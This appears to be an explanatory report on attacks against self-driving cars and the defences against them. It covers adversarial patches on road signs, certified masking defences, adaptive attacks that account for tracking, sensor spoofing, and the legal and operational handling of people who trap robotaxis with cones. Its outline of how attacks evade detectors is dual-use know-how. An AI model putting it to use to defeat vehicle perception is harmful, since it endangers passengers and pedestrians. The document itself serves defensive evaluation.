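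In a smaller test with 30 printed patches, photographed by phone from up to 9 metres away, many other defences did better than PAD. PAD found and removed the patches but sometimes mistook a person for a patch. Erasing a pedestrian from the picture causes the error the defence was meant to prevent, so developers also need to test patch removers on many ordinary street scenes.

Patches that resemble a dog or a cartoon are harder to find. Against one such design, SAC made no difference, and another defence, DIFFender, lowered the score from 73 to 68. But in these tests, patches that looked more natural were also less effective at hiding people. With no defence, the score was 73 against this design, compared with 34 against a well-known design that looks like coloured noise.

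### What a certificate guarantees

Unlike patch removers, a certified defence comes with a proof that it will work against new patch designs, within stated limits. The usual method covers parts of the image with masks, which are blank rectangles. If a mask hides the whole patch, the patch can't affect the model's answer. Because the patch's location is unknown, the software tries enough masks to hide a patch in any position.

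Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, calculated how many masks this takes. Along one side of an image L pixels long, masks of width M can cover every position of a patch of width p if there are at least

L ÷ (M − p)

of them, rounded up. For a square image of 224 pixels, a 32-pixel patch and 88-pixel masks, that makes 224 ÷ 56 = 4 along each side, or 16 in total. PatchCleanser, a widely used defence from 2022, also applies the masks in pairs, which would take up to 136 runs of the model (16 single masks and 120 pairs). CertMask instead covers every position more than once in a single round. Covering each position twice takes 32 runs in this example. At 30 images a second, PatchCleanser would need 4,080 runs a second and CertMask 960.

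Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask's certified accuracy is up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's. When the classifier gives the masked images different labels, CertMask accepts a label if the number of times it appears exactly equals the number of masks covering each position. The proof therefore has to show that an attacker cannot make a wrong label appear that many times.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, state the guarantee formally. If the defence certifies an image x, then

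g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x)

where g is the defended model's answer, and A(x) contains every image that differs from x only inside one square patch of the permitted size. The attacker may put the patch anywhere and print anything on it, and the answer will stay the same.

Older masking defences could give this guarantee only for clean images. This limits their use in cars, because a road sign may already have been altered when the car reaches it. If the defence certifies a clean image, every masked version of that image produces the same label. When someone adds a patch that fools the model, the mask that hides the patch still produces the old label, but the unmasked image produces a new one. Because the labels differ, the defence can't certify the altered image. MRCert avoids this problem by applying up to four masks at once and using different rules for clean and altered images.

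Zhou and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Patch width | Share of image covered | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified | Also certifiable after any permitted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

They also attacked 500 images directly. When they used the smaller patch, MRCert returned a correct, certified answer for 35.1% of the images in which the patch had fooled the undefended model. PatchCURE, a leading earlier defence, did so for none. Certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 33 metres.

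The limit on patch size is another problem on the road, because a sticker takes up more pixels as the car approaches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sticker 30 centimetres wide is 15 pixels across from 20 metres away, 30 from 10 metres and 60 from 5 metres. A certificate for patches up to 32 pixels wide no longer applies once the car is within about 9 metres. An attacker can also use two stickers. Neither of the two earlier defences that Zhou and colleagues compared with MRCert could certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide or larger.

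A certificate does not show that the model's answer is correct. If the model mistakes an untampered but faded sign for a speed limit, the defence may certify that mistake. The guarantee covers only the label given to one image, but a car also needs to locate each object and plan a sensible response. The guarantee does not extend to lasers, projections that cover most of the view, or cones in the road.

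Other certificates offer different guarantees. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers images that contain several kinds of object and guarantees a minimum number of correct labels under attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Chan, 2025) describes a method that guarantees a warning, rather than a corrected label, whenever a harmful patch appears on a certified image. The car's software must then determine how to respond to the warning.

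DetectorGuard certifies that a patch can't hide particular objects, and lowers performance on ordinary images by less than 1%, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*. But when Zheng and colleagues tested it on one detector against a single known patch design, its average precision was 68.5, compared with 87.4 for the uncertified NutNet. A developer who chooses a certified defence may therefore get weaker protection against familiar attacks in exchange for a guarantee against unfamiliar ones.

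### Comparing frames, cameras and maps

In a real scene, objects move smoothly from one frame to the next, and neighbouring cameras record the same ones. Software can look for breaks in either pattern. It can also remember what it has already detected, as three of the four commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested did with road signs.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compare images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. In the CARLA simulator, it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. The tests used the same three attacks as the training: blur caused by sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and false objects added to the digital image. The network would probably work much less well against a printed patch, because the patch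 is a real object that every camera records consistently.

Checks based on physical laws test whether an object's apparent size, distance and movement are consistent. *That Person Moves Like a Car*, a 2023 paper by Man and colleagues, describes a check that can flag an object classified as a person but moving like a car. A size check works similarly. If an object looks like a standard stop sign 30 metres away but the LiDAR measures 10 metres, it is only a third of the standard size. But a road worker's handheld sign is also smaller than standard, so a strict rule would reject some signs that the car must obey.

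The false-shadow check for LiDAR often flagged normal data. Comparing signs with a stored map takes little computing time, but it doesn't help with temporary signs or when a laser attack has shifted the car's estimated position.

### Independent safety checks

Independent safety checks block a dangerous manoeuvre whatever caused it, but they can also make a car too cautious. Sahu and colleagues compared two driving programs in CARLA: Transfuser, which has no such check, and InterFuser, which does. They scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and for running red lights or stop signs, so 100 is a perfect score. These are the results for the blur attack:

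| Frames blurred | Transfuser score | InterFuser score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |

InterFuser withstood occasional blur much better, which Sahu and colleagues credit to its safety controller. The controller's caution also made InterFuser stop unnecessarily when there was no attack, and it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Neither program could cope when every frame was blurred. These figures come from one route of 1,130 metres. InterFuser finished it when one frame in 11 was blurred but not when every frame was clear, so differences between individual runs may explain part of the results.

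If a car stops whenever its software suspects an attack, an attacker can halt it by triggering the detector, even if they can't make the car misread a sign. The attacker gains less if the car slows down or checks another sensor instead.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Researchers have learned to insist on adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner described how to bypass ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers knew nothing about the new detector, so its perfect score came from an easier test.

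Adaptive attacks bypassed several of the patch removers that Zheng and colleagues studied. LGS detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so a smoother patch could evade it. Zmask and Jedi were harder to bypass because they detect properties that make a patch effective, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. PAD was largely unaffected too, but partly because its complex model makes it hard to calculate how to improve a patch. This gives less reason for confidence, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences which merely obstruct that calculation can give a false sense of security.

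Object tracking is a well-documented case of a defence that looked strong and then failed. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs on a real road, measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance, and applied those error rates to a simulated car. The most effective published pattern hid the sign in 71.2% of cases on average, yet the car did not cross the stop line in any test at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The patterns seldom worked while the car was still far enough away to brake, so its tracking software always registered the sign in time.

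The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's tracking and braking. At the speeds they retested, the car now ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. They also tested one redesigned attack with different tracking and braking settings, including a tracker that kept a sign in memory until the detector had missed it for 40 consecutive frames. The car still ran the sign in about 98% of these runs.

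Tracking protected the car only from attackers who had not planned for it. This result doesn't apply directly to the commercial cars that remember a sign until they pass it, and the later tests on those cars did not include the attacks redesigned to account for tracking.

### Four hundred needless stops a week

Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars drove over four million miles a week. If a detector caused one needless stop every 10,000 miles, the fleet would make 400 needless stops a week. Suppose, for illustration, that someone tries to deceive one of the cars once every million miles, and that the detector catches 99% of these attempts:

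| One false alarm per | False alarms a week | Real attacks caught a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 4,000 | About 4 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 miles | 400 | About 4 | 1% |
| 100,000 miles | 40 | About 4 | 9% |

In this example, improving the catch rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more attack every 25 weeks, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would spare passengers and other drivers 360 needless stops every week. Real attacks are so rare here that most alarms are false, even with a very accurate detector. Staff who answer 100 alarms to find one attack may start to dismiss them all.

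Researchers usually report errors per image, which makes them look smaller than they would across a fleet. A fleet that drives four million miles a week at an average of 20 mph is on the road for 200,000 hours. If each vehicle's detector runs 10 times a second, the fleet makes 7.2 billion checks in that week. To stay at 400 false alarms a week, the detectors could raise only one in every 18 million checks.

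No published test described here comes close to measuring such a low rate. Sahu and colleagues tested 1,780 samples without an attack and got no false alarms. The true rate could still be about one in 590, or a false alarm roughly every 10 minutes at one check a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but not when the same glare sets off all of them.

### From one model to a car in service

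No single test can answer every question about a defence, so developers work through a series of increasingly realistic ones:

| Stage | What runs | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | One model on stored images | How often the model errs | Tracking, planning and braking |
| Simulation with recorded drives | The driving software on stored sensor data | How errors reach the planner | The effect of the car's own movements |
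| Closed-loop test | Software that drives a simulated or small real vehicle | Whether an error ends in a missed stop or a crash | Full-size hardware and real traffic |
| Closed track | A full-size car with dummies and props | Real sensors, delays and braking | Rare scenes and unpredictable people |
| Monitored service | Cars on public roads, with detailed logs | How often needless stops happen | Attacks too rare to measure |

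In the stop-sign study, the attack had a 71% success rate in a component test but caused no violations in a closed loop, which shows how much a conclusion can change between the first and third stages. Results also depend on the object being attacked. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tested an older pattern that hides a pedestrian, the simulated car hit the person in about 47% of runs, even before they redesigned the attack.

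The simulation may also have overstated the tracker's performance. It dropped each detection at random according to the measured error rate, but errors caused by a real pattern tend to cluster. Each stop-sign test had 10 runs at each speed, and zero violations in so few runs is compatible with a true rate as high as one in four.

Tests on real hardware can reveal delays that simulations miss. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used small research vehicles that steered by camera, with 10 trials for each attack. One attack recalculated a harmful change to the camera image as the vehicle drove, which made the vehicle steer wrongly. It also caused a slowdown that a component test would have missed, increasing processing time by 3,360%, which cut the frame rate by more than two-thirds.

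The overload came from the attack's own calculations, which ran on the vehicle's computer, so a printed pattern would not cause it. Most of the attacks in the study also assumed that someone had already broken into the software. The projected lane lines were the exception, and they changed the steering without slowing the computer. Some of the paper's figures call for caution, such as a failure rate of 3.2% for an attack with only 10 trials.

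Still, the overload matters for defences, because a program that examines dozens of masked copies of each frame would need processing time on the same computer. The researchers judged some computationally heavy defences too slow for their vehicles and did not test them. They measured steering and delay, not collisions, so a developer would still need a track test to show whether a vehicle recovers in time.

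Developers can run new software on board a full-size car without giving it control, before they let it drive. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with three kinds of path-predicting model on an Audi Q8 in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*. On normal data, all three had average errors below 0.08 metres. The researchers then changed each number in the models' description of the scene by up to 0.05, or 5 centimetres for a position in metres. The strongest attack pushed the end of the predicted path off by as much as 8 metres. The effect differed between models, even though their accuracy on normal data was almost the same.

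Mohan and colleagues altered the internal data directly, so they did not show that any object on a street could cause such an error. The predictions also never reached the steering, so the test could not show whether the car would have corrected itself.

Monitored service is the best stage for measuring false alarms. To be 95% confident that needless stops occur less than once in 10,000 miles, a developer needs about 30,000 miles without one. Waymo's fleet drives that far in roughly 75 minutes. But the fleet might encounter too few real attacks in a year to measure how many a detector catches, so developers have to measure that in the earlier stages.

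### Ranking the threats

Developers can't defend equally against everything, so they rank threats by how likely each one is and how much harm it could do. For likelihood, they consider the skill, equipment, time and access an attacker would need, as well as how often the attack has happened. For harm, they consider injuries first, then loss of service and cost. The ratings below are a judgement based on the evidence from streets and experiments:

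| | Cones on or around a robotaxi | Patch on a road sign | LiDAR spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes | A few cones | A printed design and specialist knowledge | Costly equipment and an expert team |
| Strongest evidence | Dozens of cars stopped in San Francisco; about 30 incidents in Denver | 2 of 30 combinations worked on commercial cars | Pedestrian hidden from a sensor on a car at 60 km/h |
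| Likelihood | High | Low | Very low |
| Likely harm | Blocked lane or trapped passenger | Missed stop sign or wrong speed | Collision with an undetected person |
| Severity | Usually low | Moderate to high | Severe |

Multiplying likelihood by harm gives a rough ranking of attacks, but the ranking depends on guesses. Suppose a cone incident causes one unit of harm and happens 1,000 times a year, while a collision caused by LiDAR spoofing causes 100,000 units and happens once in 100 years. Each then averages 1,000 units a year. If the collision happens once in 10 years instead, LiDAR spoofing averages ten times as much harm as cone incidents, and nobody has enough data to tell these two collision rates apart.

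Cheap defences that also prevent ordinary failures are therefore a sensible place to start. A planner that can get past a harmless box also helps on streets with badly placed bins, and a car that slows down when its LiDAR data degrades is also safer in fog. Developers should also revisit the ranking regularly, because an attack that needs an expert team today may need much less expertise once someone sells the equipment.

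### What the standards require

*ISO/SAE 21434* (2021) is an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to identify threats, rate their impact and feasibility, and manage the resulting risks from the first design until the vehicle is scrapped. It doesn't prescribe any particular defence.

*ISO 21448* (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate. A typical example is a camera misreading a dirty sign. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and test both known and unknown scenarios. The standard includes misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee but excludes cybersecurity threats. A faded sign therefore falls under *ISO 21448*, but a sign deliberately altered to fool the camera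 is harder to place, even though the car may make the same mistake. A developer with separate safety and security teams needs to make sure that one of them covers altered signs.

UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. To get approval for a new type of vehicle, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, which authorities must reassess at least every three years. It must also assess the risks to that vehicle type, test its protections, monitor for attacks once the vehicles are on the road, and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects. The regulation doesn't cover Waymo's American fleet because the United States doesn't apply it.

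None of the three sets a maximum rate of false alarms or a minimum share of attacks that a vehicle must withstand. Each manufacturer must choose and justify those figures itself.

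## What can operators, police and courts do about interference?

When someone boxes in a robotaxi with passengers inside, the company's remote staff and the police have to get the passengers out, because better perception software won't. What staff and police do in the first hour can determine whether a prosecutor later has a case.

### From the first cone to the next passenger

If a man parks in front of a self-driving car with passengers inside, sets cones around it and starts hitting the windows, the car stays still as it would for a road crew. The operator therefore needs another way to recognise an attack. Useful signs include cones that appear only after the car has stopped and a person who stays within arm's reach. A passenger pressing the support button is stronger evidence than either. A false alarm does little harm, because an employee can look through the cameras before doing anything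 else.

Remote staff can also look inside the car. When a passenger doesn't get out at the destination, an employee checks the cabin cameras and tries to speak to them, according to Westword (2025), which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. During an attack, staff could use the same link to tell passengers whether the doors are locked and the police are coming. Waymo generally advises riders to stay inside, but someone watching the exterior cameras may judge better than a frightened passenger when to get out instead, for instance if the attacker has lit a fire.

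Waymo sometimes contacts the police itself. *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (Phan, 2026) reports that the company alerted officers and stopped a ride in July 2026. Police said two 15-year-olds had been drinking and firing gel pellets from the car. But neither the police nor Waymo's customer service was much help during the six-minute attack on Doug Fulop's car in January, according to Futurism. The car had room to leave only when the attacker turned towards a crowd that had gathered to cheer him on.

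Once the attacker has gone, someone may only need to pick up the cones to free the car. If the car still doesn't move, officers need to know how to reach the company and how to take the car out of autonomous mode. California requires driverless operators to give the police and fire services a plan that covers this. Officers may not be able to direct the car with hand signals alone. William White, a police lieutenant in Austin, told PERF, a police research organisation, that Cruise's cars had failed to follow motorcycle officers directing traffic. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. The car inched forward as a police car pulled up behind it, and an officer had to step in, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

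Before it cleans a car, the company should photograph the damage and save the sensor logs, the exchange with remote staff, and the video from before and during the stop. It also needs a separate repair bill for each car. In Denver, Waymo sent the egged cars for cleaning, and prosecutors began collecting evidence of damage only later, when the egg had presumably been washed off.

Dried egg on a sensor window can leave a blind patch, and a blow to the roof can knock a LiDAR out of alignment. A technician should therefore clean the sensors, compare their readings with one another and drive the car a short way without passengers before returning it to service. The operator should also look after any passengers affected. Waymo refunded the rider who filmed an egging in Denver, according to Virgilio's *Altro che hacker*.

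### Should a car under attack be able to move?

Virgilio argues that a human taxi driver in Denver would probably have tried to get away, even by making a normally forbidden manoeuvre. Fulop told the New York Times that "this can't be the policy to be trapped there." He wants Waymo to change its policy of stopping for anyone nearby, and says he will avoid its cars at night until it does.

The simplest change would be to let the car edge away by itself. This would get passengers out of some attacks and give attackers less reason to trap them. A car's sensors also cover more of its surroundings than a driver can watch at once. But the software would have to distinguish an attacker from a police officer or an injured person asking for help. Even a slow-moving car can hurt someone. At 2 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared travels about 58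 centimetres, far enough to roll over a foot.

The car may also lose track of the person it is trying to avoid, which could kill an attacker crouching by its rear wheel. In the collision behind one of Waymo's November recalls, the car rolled forward because passing vehicles had hidden the officer who stopped it and the junction looked clear, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the recall filing on the enthusiast site AutoSpies.

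Cones are a more promising case. In Denver, the cars' cameras could have recorded the man placing them around a car that had already stopped. A remote assistant who saw this could tell the car that it may push the cones aside. The assistant could still be wrong, since a road crew might close a lane around a stopped car, but crews usually wear vests and have a vehicle with lights.

Passengers have the strongest claim to an override because they are the ones in danger. They also know things that staff may not, such as whether the attacker has threatened to kill them. But a passenger in the back seat sees little of the road beside the car and may be panicking, drunk or too young to drive. An override could also make the passenger legally responsible for what the car hits.

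Riders would also be tempted to press the button when they were not under attack. If one ride in a million involved an attack in which moving would help, and a passenger pressed the button out of impatience on one ride in 100,000, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would produce about two genuine presses and 20 impatient ones every five weeks. Staff could screen out most of the impatient ones if the button sent them an urgent request instead of moving the car. Direct control of the horn would be safer to give passengers, because the worst likely misuse is noise. Sherman Watson couldn't sound the horn during the attack in the Marina District.

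Remote movement lets a trained operator, who isn't under attack and can speak to the police, decide whether to move the car. Tesla already allows a limited form of it. Its drawbacks are that it depends on a connection and involves a delay. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to return, a car moving at 2 mph covers about 1.3 metres before it starts to brake. Someone who broke into the link could also move cars at will, which is much worse than a car that won't move.

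These options work better together. A remote assistant could confirm the attack and authorise the car to leave, while the onboard software chose the path and could still block the move. The car would drive only through an empty gap, at walking pace, and stop if anyone stepped into it. This would deal with cones and with an attacker who stays on one side of the car. It would not have freed Fulop while a man had his hands on the car, and no arrangement that protects people outside the car could guarantee escape in that situation.

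### No charge in Denver, an arrest in Philadelphia

On 16 October 2026 a Waymo investigator reported seven of the Denver incidents to the police, according to Virgilio. The deputy district attorney, Philip Reinert, decided that criminal charges were not appropriate. Jalopnik quotes his office as saying, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." After the case became public, the office changed its approach. Tangermann reports that its spokesman said it was collecting evidence of potential damage and would work with the City Attorney to find "the most appropriate legal mechanism to make this behavior stop". Stumpf reported no decision by early December.

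Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, thinks the cleaning costs probably amount to criminal mischief, the state's offence of knowingly damaging someone else's property, according to HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of a Daily Mail story. Colorado grades this offence by the cost of the damage, but the reported costs differ. If $2,000 covers all 30 or so incidents, each cost about $67. Virgilio applies slightly more than $2,000 to the seven reported incidents, or about $290 each, while HeadTopics gives about $800 per incident. A bill for each car would show the actual cost.

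Focusing on the eggs also overlooks the more serious conduct: the man stopped cars in the street and, at least once, delayed a passenger. Colorado has a separate offence of obstructing a street, which doesn't require damage. HeadTopics mentions obstruction as a possible charge, and it seems to fit better than criminal mischief because he mainly used a parked car and some cones.

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, also damaged nothing when she stood in front of an Uber Eats robot in central Philadelphia on 14 October. She had been doing this for months to protest against the loss of delivery jobs. This time a larger crowd than usual gathered, and someone called the police. HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*, a repost of CNN's story, says she was holding a jar of enchilada sauce and a takeaway biryani.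 Officers told her several times to move, and when she refused, they handcuffed her and put her in a squad car.

Police responded to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot" but gave Marvin a notice for disorderly conduct, according to *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026). Marvin plans to contest the notice, arguing that the First Amendment protects her protest. News reports up to the end of October mention no ruling. She told CNN she would keep blocking robots.

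Police took Marvin away in handcuffs after he delayed one lunch delivery, but a man in Denver who trapped about 30 cars faced no charge. This is partly because the officers had Marvin in front of them, while nobody had publicly identified the Denver man. The two offences also depend on different facts, because Denver's prosecutors were looking for damage and Philadelphia's officers acted on Marvin's refusal to obey them. If police had reached the Denver man while his cones were still in the road, they could have ordered him to remove them, and a refusal might have made him much easier to charge.

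Marvin may have an argument besides free speech. Pennsylvania's general disorderly conduct law covers fighting, unreasonable noise, obscene language, and creating a hazardous or physically offensive condition that serves no legitimate purpose. If the notice rests on that law, a prosecutor would have to show that standing still with her shopping falls into one of those categories.

### Which laws apply

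Most of the laws that could apply are older than the vehicles:

| Kind of law | What it usually depends on | Where it fits well | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism or criminal mischief | Damage to someone else's property | Slashed tyres, broken sensors | Cones; eggs that wash off |
| Obstruction | Blocking a street or pavement | A car boxed in on a busy road | A robot delayed while people can still pass |
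| Disorderly conduct | Disturbing public order | A violent scene in a crowd | A quiet protest |
| Endangerment | Putting people at risk | A hidden stop sign, a laser aimed at a moving car | An empty car parked safely |
| Civil claim | A loss and a known person who caused it | Repair bills, lost fares | An attacker nobody can identify or who can't pay |

San Francisco's prosecutors have had an easier task because the damage was obvious. They charged Walker Reed Quinn with three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 in damage and one count causing less than $400 with prior convictions, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that the complaint also accuses him of diving onto a Waymo's bonnet on 4 July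 2025 and putting a cone on its sensors. He was allegedly on release in other felony cases at the time, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo.

In some countries, interfering with traffic can be a crime if it creates danger, even if it causes no damage. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to intentionally put something on a road, or interfere with a vehicle or traffic sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Germany's criminal code punishes people who endanger others by creating obstacles in road traffic. These laws could apply to someone who put a sticker on a stop sign to mislead a robotaxi, and prosecutors would not have to show that the sticker did lasting harm to the sign. The laws are less useful against someone who put a traffic cone on a stationary, empty car on a quiet street.

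Laws written for automated vehicles mostly regulate the machines and their operators. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020, which is in force, treats delivery robots as pedestrians. Drivers must yield to them at crossings, and the robots must yield to people and cyclists, according to Hindustan Times. Operators who break the state's rules face fines of $25 to $1,000, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026). Police have warned that people who damage the robots could face criminal mischief or city-code charges, the same article reports. The charge against Marvin came from ordinary public-order law, not from Act 106. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise focuses on who may put a self-driving vehicle on the road and who is responsible for what it does.

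Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) reported in March that city leaders in Boston and Seattle were proposing ordinances to ban automated vehicles. New York and Washington, DC, already required a human operator at the wheel. Cities may not have the power to impose such rules. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), guidance from an association of city transport officials, advises them to check first what their state lets them regulate. Denver's transport department told CBS News that it had no regulatory role over Waymo as long as the cars followed traffic law.

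A new offence of interfering with an automated vehicle could cover acts that fall between the existing offences of damage and obstruction. But if lawmakers defined it as causing such a vehicle to stop, it would also cover pedestrians who stepped off a kerb in front of one. A narrower offence could require either an intent to trap or mislead the vehicle and a real risk to someone, or a refusal to move after a warning.

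### Protest on the pavement

Marvin argues that a pavement belongs to people. She says she never blocks pedestrians and that the worst result is a lunch 15 minutes late. "I wasn't impeding any persons. I was impeding a machine," she told CNN. She regards the conversations this starts with passers-by as part of the protest. Others told her it was unfair to customers who had paid for a delivery.

A robot's duty to yield only partly supports Marvin's case. It determines who goes first when a person and a robot meet, but it doesn't clearly give the person a right to hold the robot there. American courts also let the authorities limit the time, place and manner of a protest, provided that the limits don't depend on the message and leave people other ways to express it. Marvin could, for example, hand out leaflets beside the robot. She would presumably reply that few people stop to talk to someone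 handing out leaflets, and the crowd on 14 October gives that view some support.

Operators, police and courts should give a good deal of weight to whether a vehicle is empty or occupied. A ban on the protest would treat briefly delaying a food delivery like threatening a person, while a right to block any machine would leave robotaxi passengers without protection. Safe Street Rebel drew roughly this line with its rule against placing cones on occupied cars. KQED placed the group's cones in San Francisco's long tradition of street theatre, but trapping a frightened passenger or holding up an ambulance goes well beyond that.

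When someone peacefully protests over a delivery robot, officers could first ask the operator to reroute it. Marvin had stood in front of robots for seven months without getting national coverage for her cause. Her arrest let one delivery through, but it also brought that coverage.

### Cameras as witnesses

Recordings have helped to identify some suspects. Footage from Waymo's cars led to a woman's arrest over the San Francisco tyre slashings of June 2024, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Woman tire-slashed 17 robotaxis, prosecutors say. But Waymo was watching* (2024). She pleaded not guilty, and a judge held her without bail. Her public defender said she needed help rather than jail, and accused the district attorney of punishing poor people to benefit corporations.

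It is less clear whether cameras deter anyone. Stumpf notes that the Denver police have photographs and video of the man with the eggs, but he continued for weeks. People who film their own attacks for an audience may welcome being recorded.

Cameras on self-driving cars mostly reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Michigan Public (2026) reports that some Waymo cars carry as many as 29 cameras, and footage from one helped police investigate a hit-and-run in Los Angeles. Alessandro Acquisti, who teaches information technology at MIT, accepts that a carrier may have a duty to report a crime, but warns against using such duties as a pretext for collecting unlimited identifiable data for unspecified purposes.

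Waymo has said its systems "are not designed to use this data to identify individual people", but a police officer can still recognise a face in the cars' video. The San Francisco Standard's *Robotaxi burning puts both police and Waymo in the hot seat* (2024) explains that the cars record continuously and Waymo can hand over footage voluntarily or wait for a subpoena. After the Chinatown fire, the company said it was cooperating with the police but did not answer when asked whether it had shared video.

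An operator could keep footage from the minutes around a confirmed incident and delete routine footage quickly. It could also require a warrant before giving police anything else, except in an emergency, and publish the number of police requests it receives. Passengers should be able to get the recording of an attack on them, which Waymo refused to give Watson.

### Talking to residents first

Arrests and camera footage help only after the damage is done, but companies and cities could discuss some causes of the anger earlier. Axios cites research from the University of California, San Diego, in which people worried more about losing jobs to robotaxis than about safety, and 85% said driverless cars would cause unemployment among ride-hailing and delivery drivers. A public meeting can't resolve the conflict over jobs, but officials could at least ask about pick-up points, night-time noise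 and which streets the cars should avoid.

NACTO recommends that cities begin studying the rules before any fleet arrives. Waymo's introduction to Denver was less open. According to Government Technology, the company held a private reception for journalists and "special guests", then told The Denver Post that it would answer only written questions. Consultation might not have changed the mind of someone set on stopping the cars with traffic cones, but it could have given other critics somewhere to take their complaints.

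### What the incident reports leave out

US federal reporting on automated vehicles centres on crashes. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, collects a report after each crash that meets its conditions. A third-party copy of one report, from Denver in January 2026, gives the vehicle, place, speed and level of damage, whether the automated system was driving, and a short narrative. The copy has no separate heading for deliberate interference, although the narrative could mention it. The copy may omit some of the federal form's fields, so the form itself may have such a heading. A car that is stopped by a cone without crashing may never appear in these reports.

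California's count of stoppages includes more incidents, because a car doesn't have to crash to be counted. But the count can include both a car deliberately stopped with a cone and one that stopped because a traffic light was out. A regulator who saw only the total couldn't tell whether people were interfering with the cars or the software was failing.

A more useful report would record the cause as confirmed interference, suspected interference, malfunction or unknown. It would also say how long the car was stopped, whether anyone was inside, whether an emergency vehicle had to wait, and how the car got free. The "unknown" category matters because companies have an interest in blaming vandals for stops their own software caused. Regulators could check for this by requesting video from a random sample of cases.
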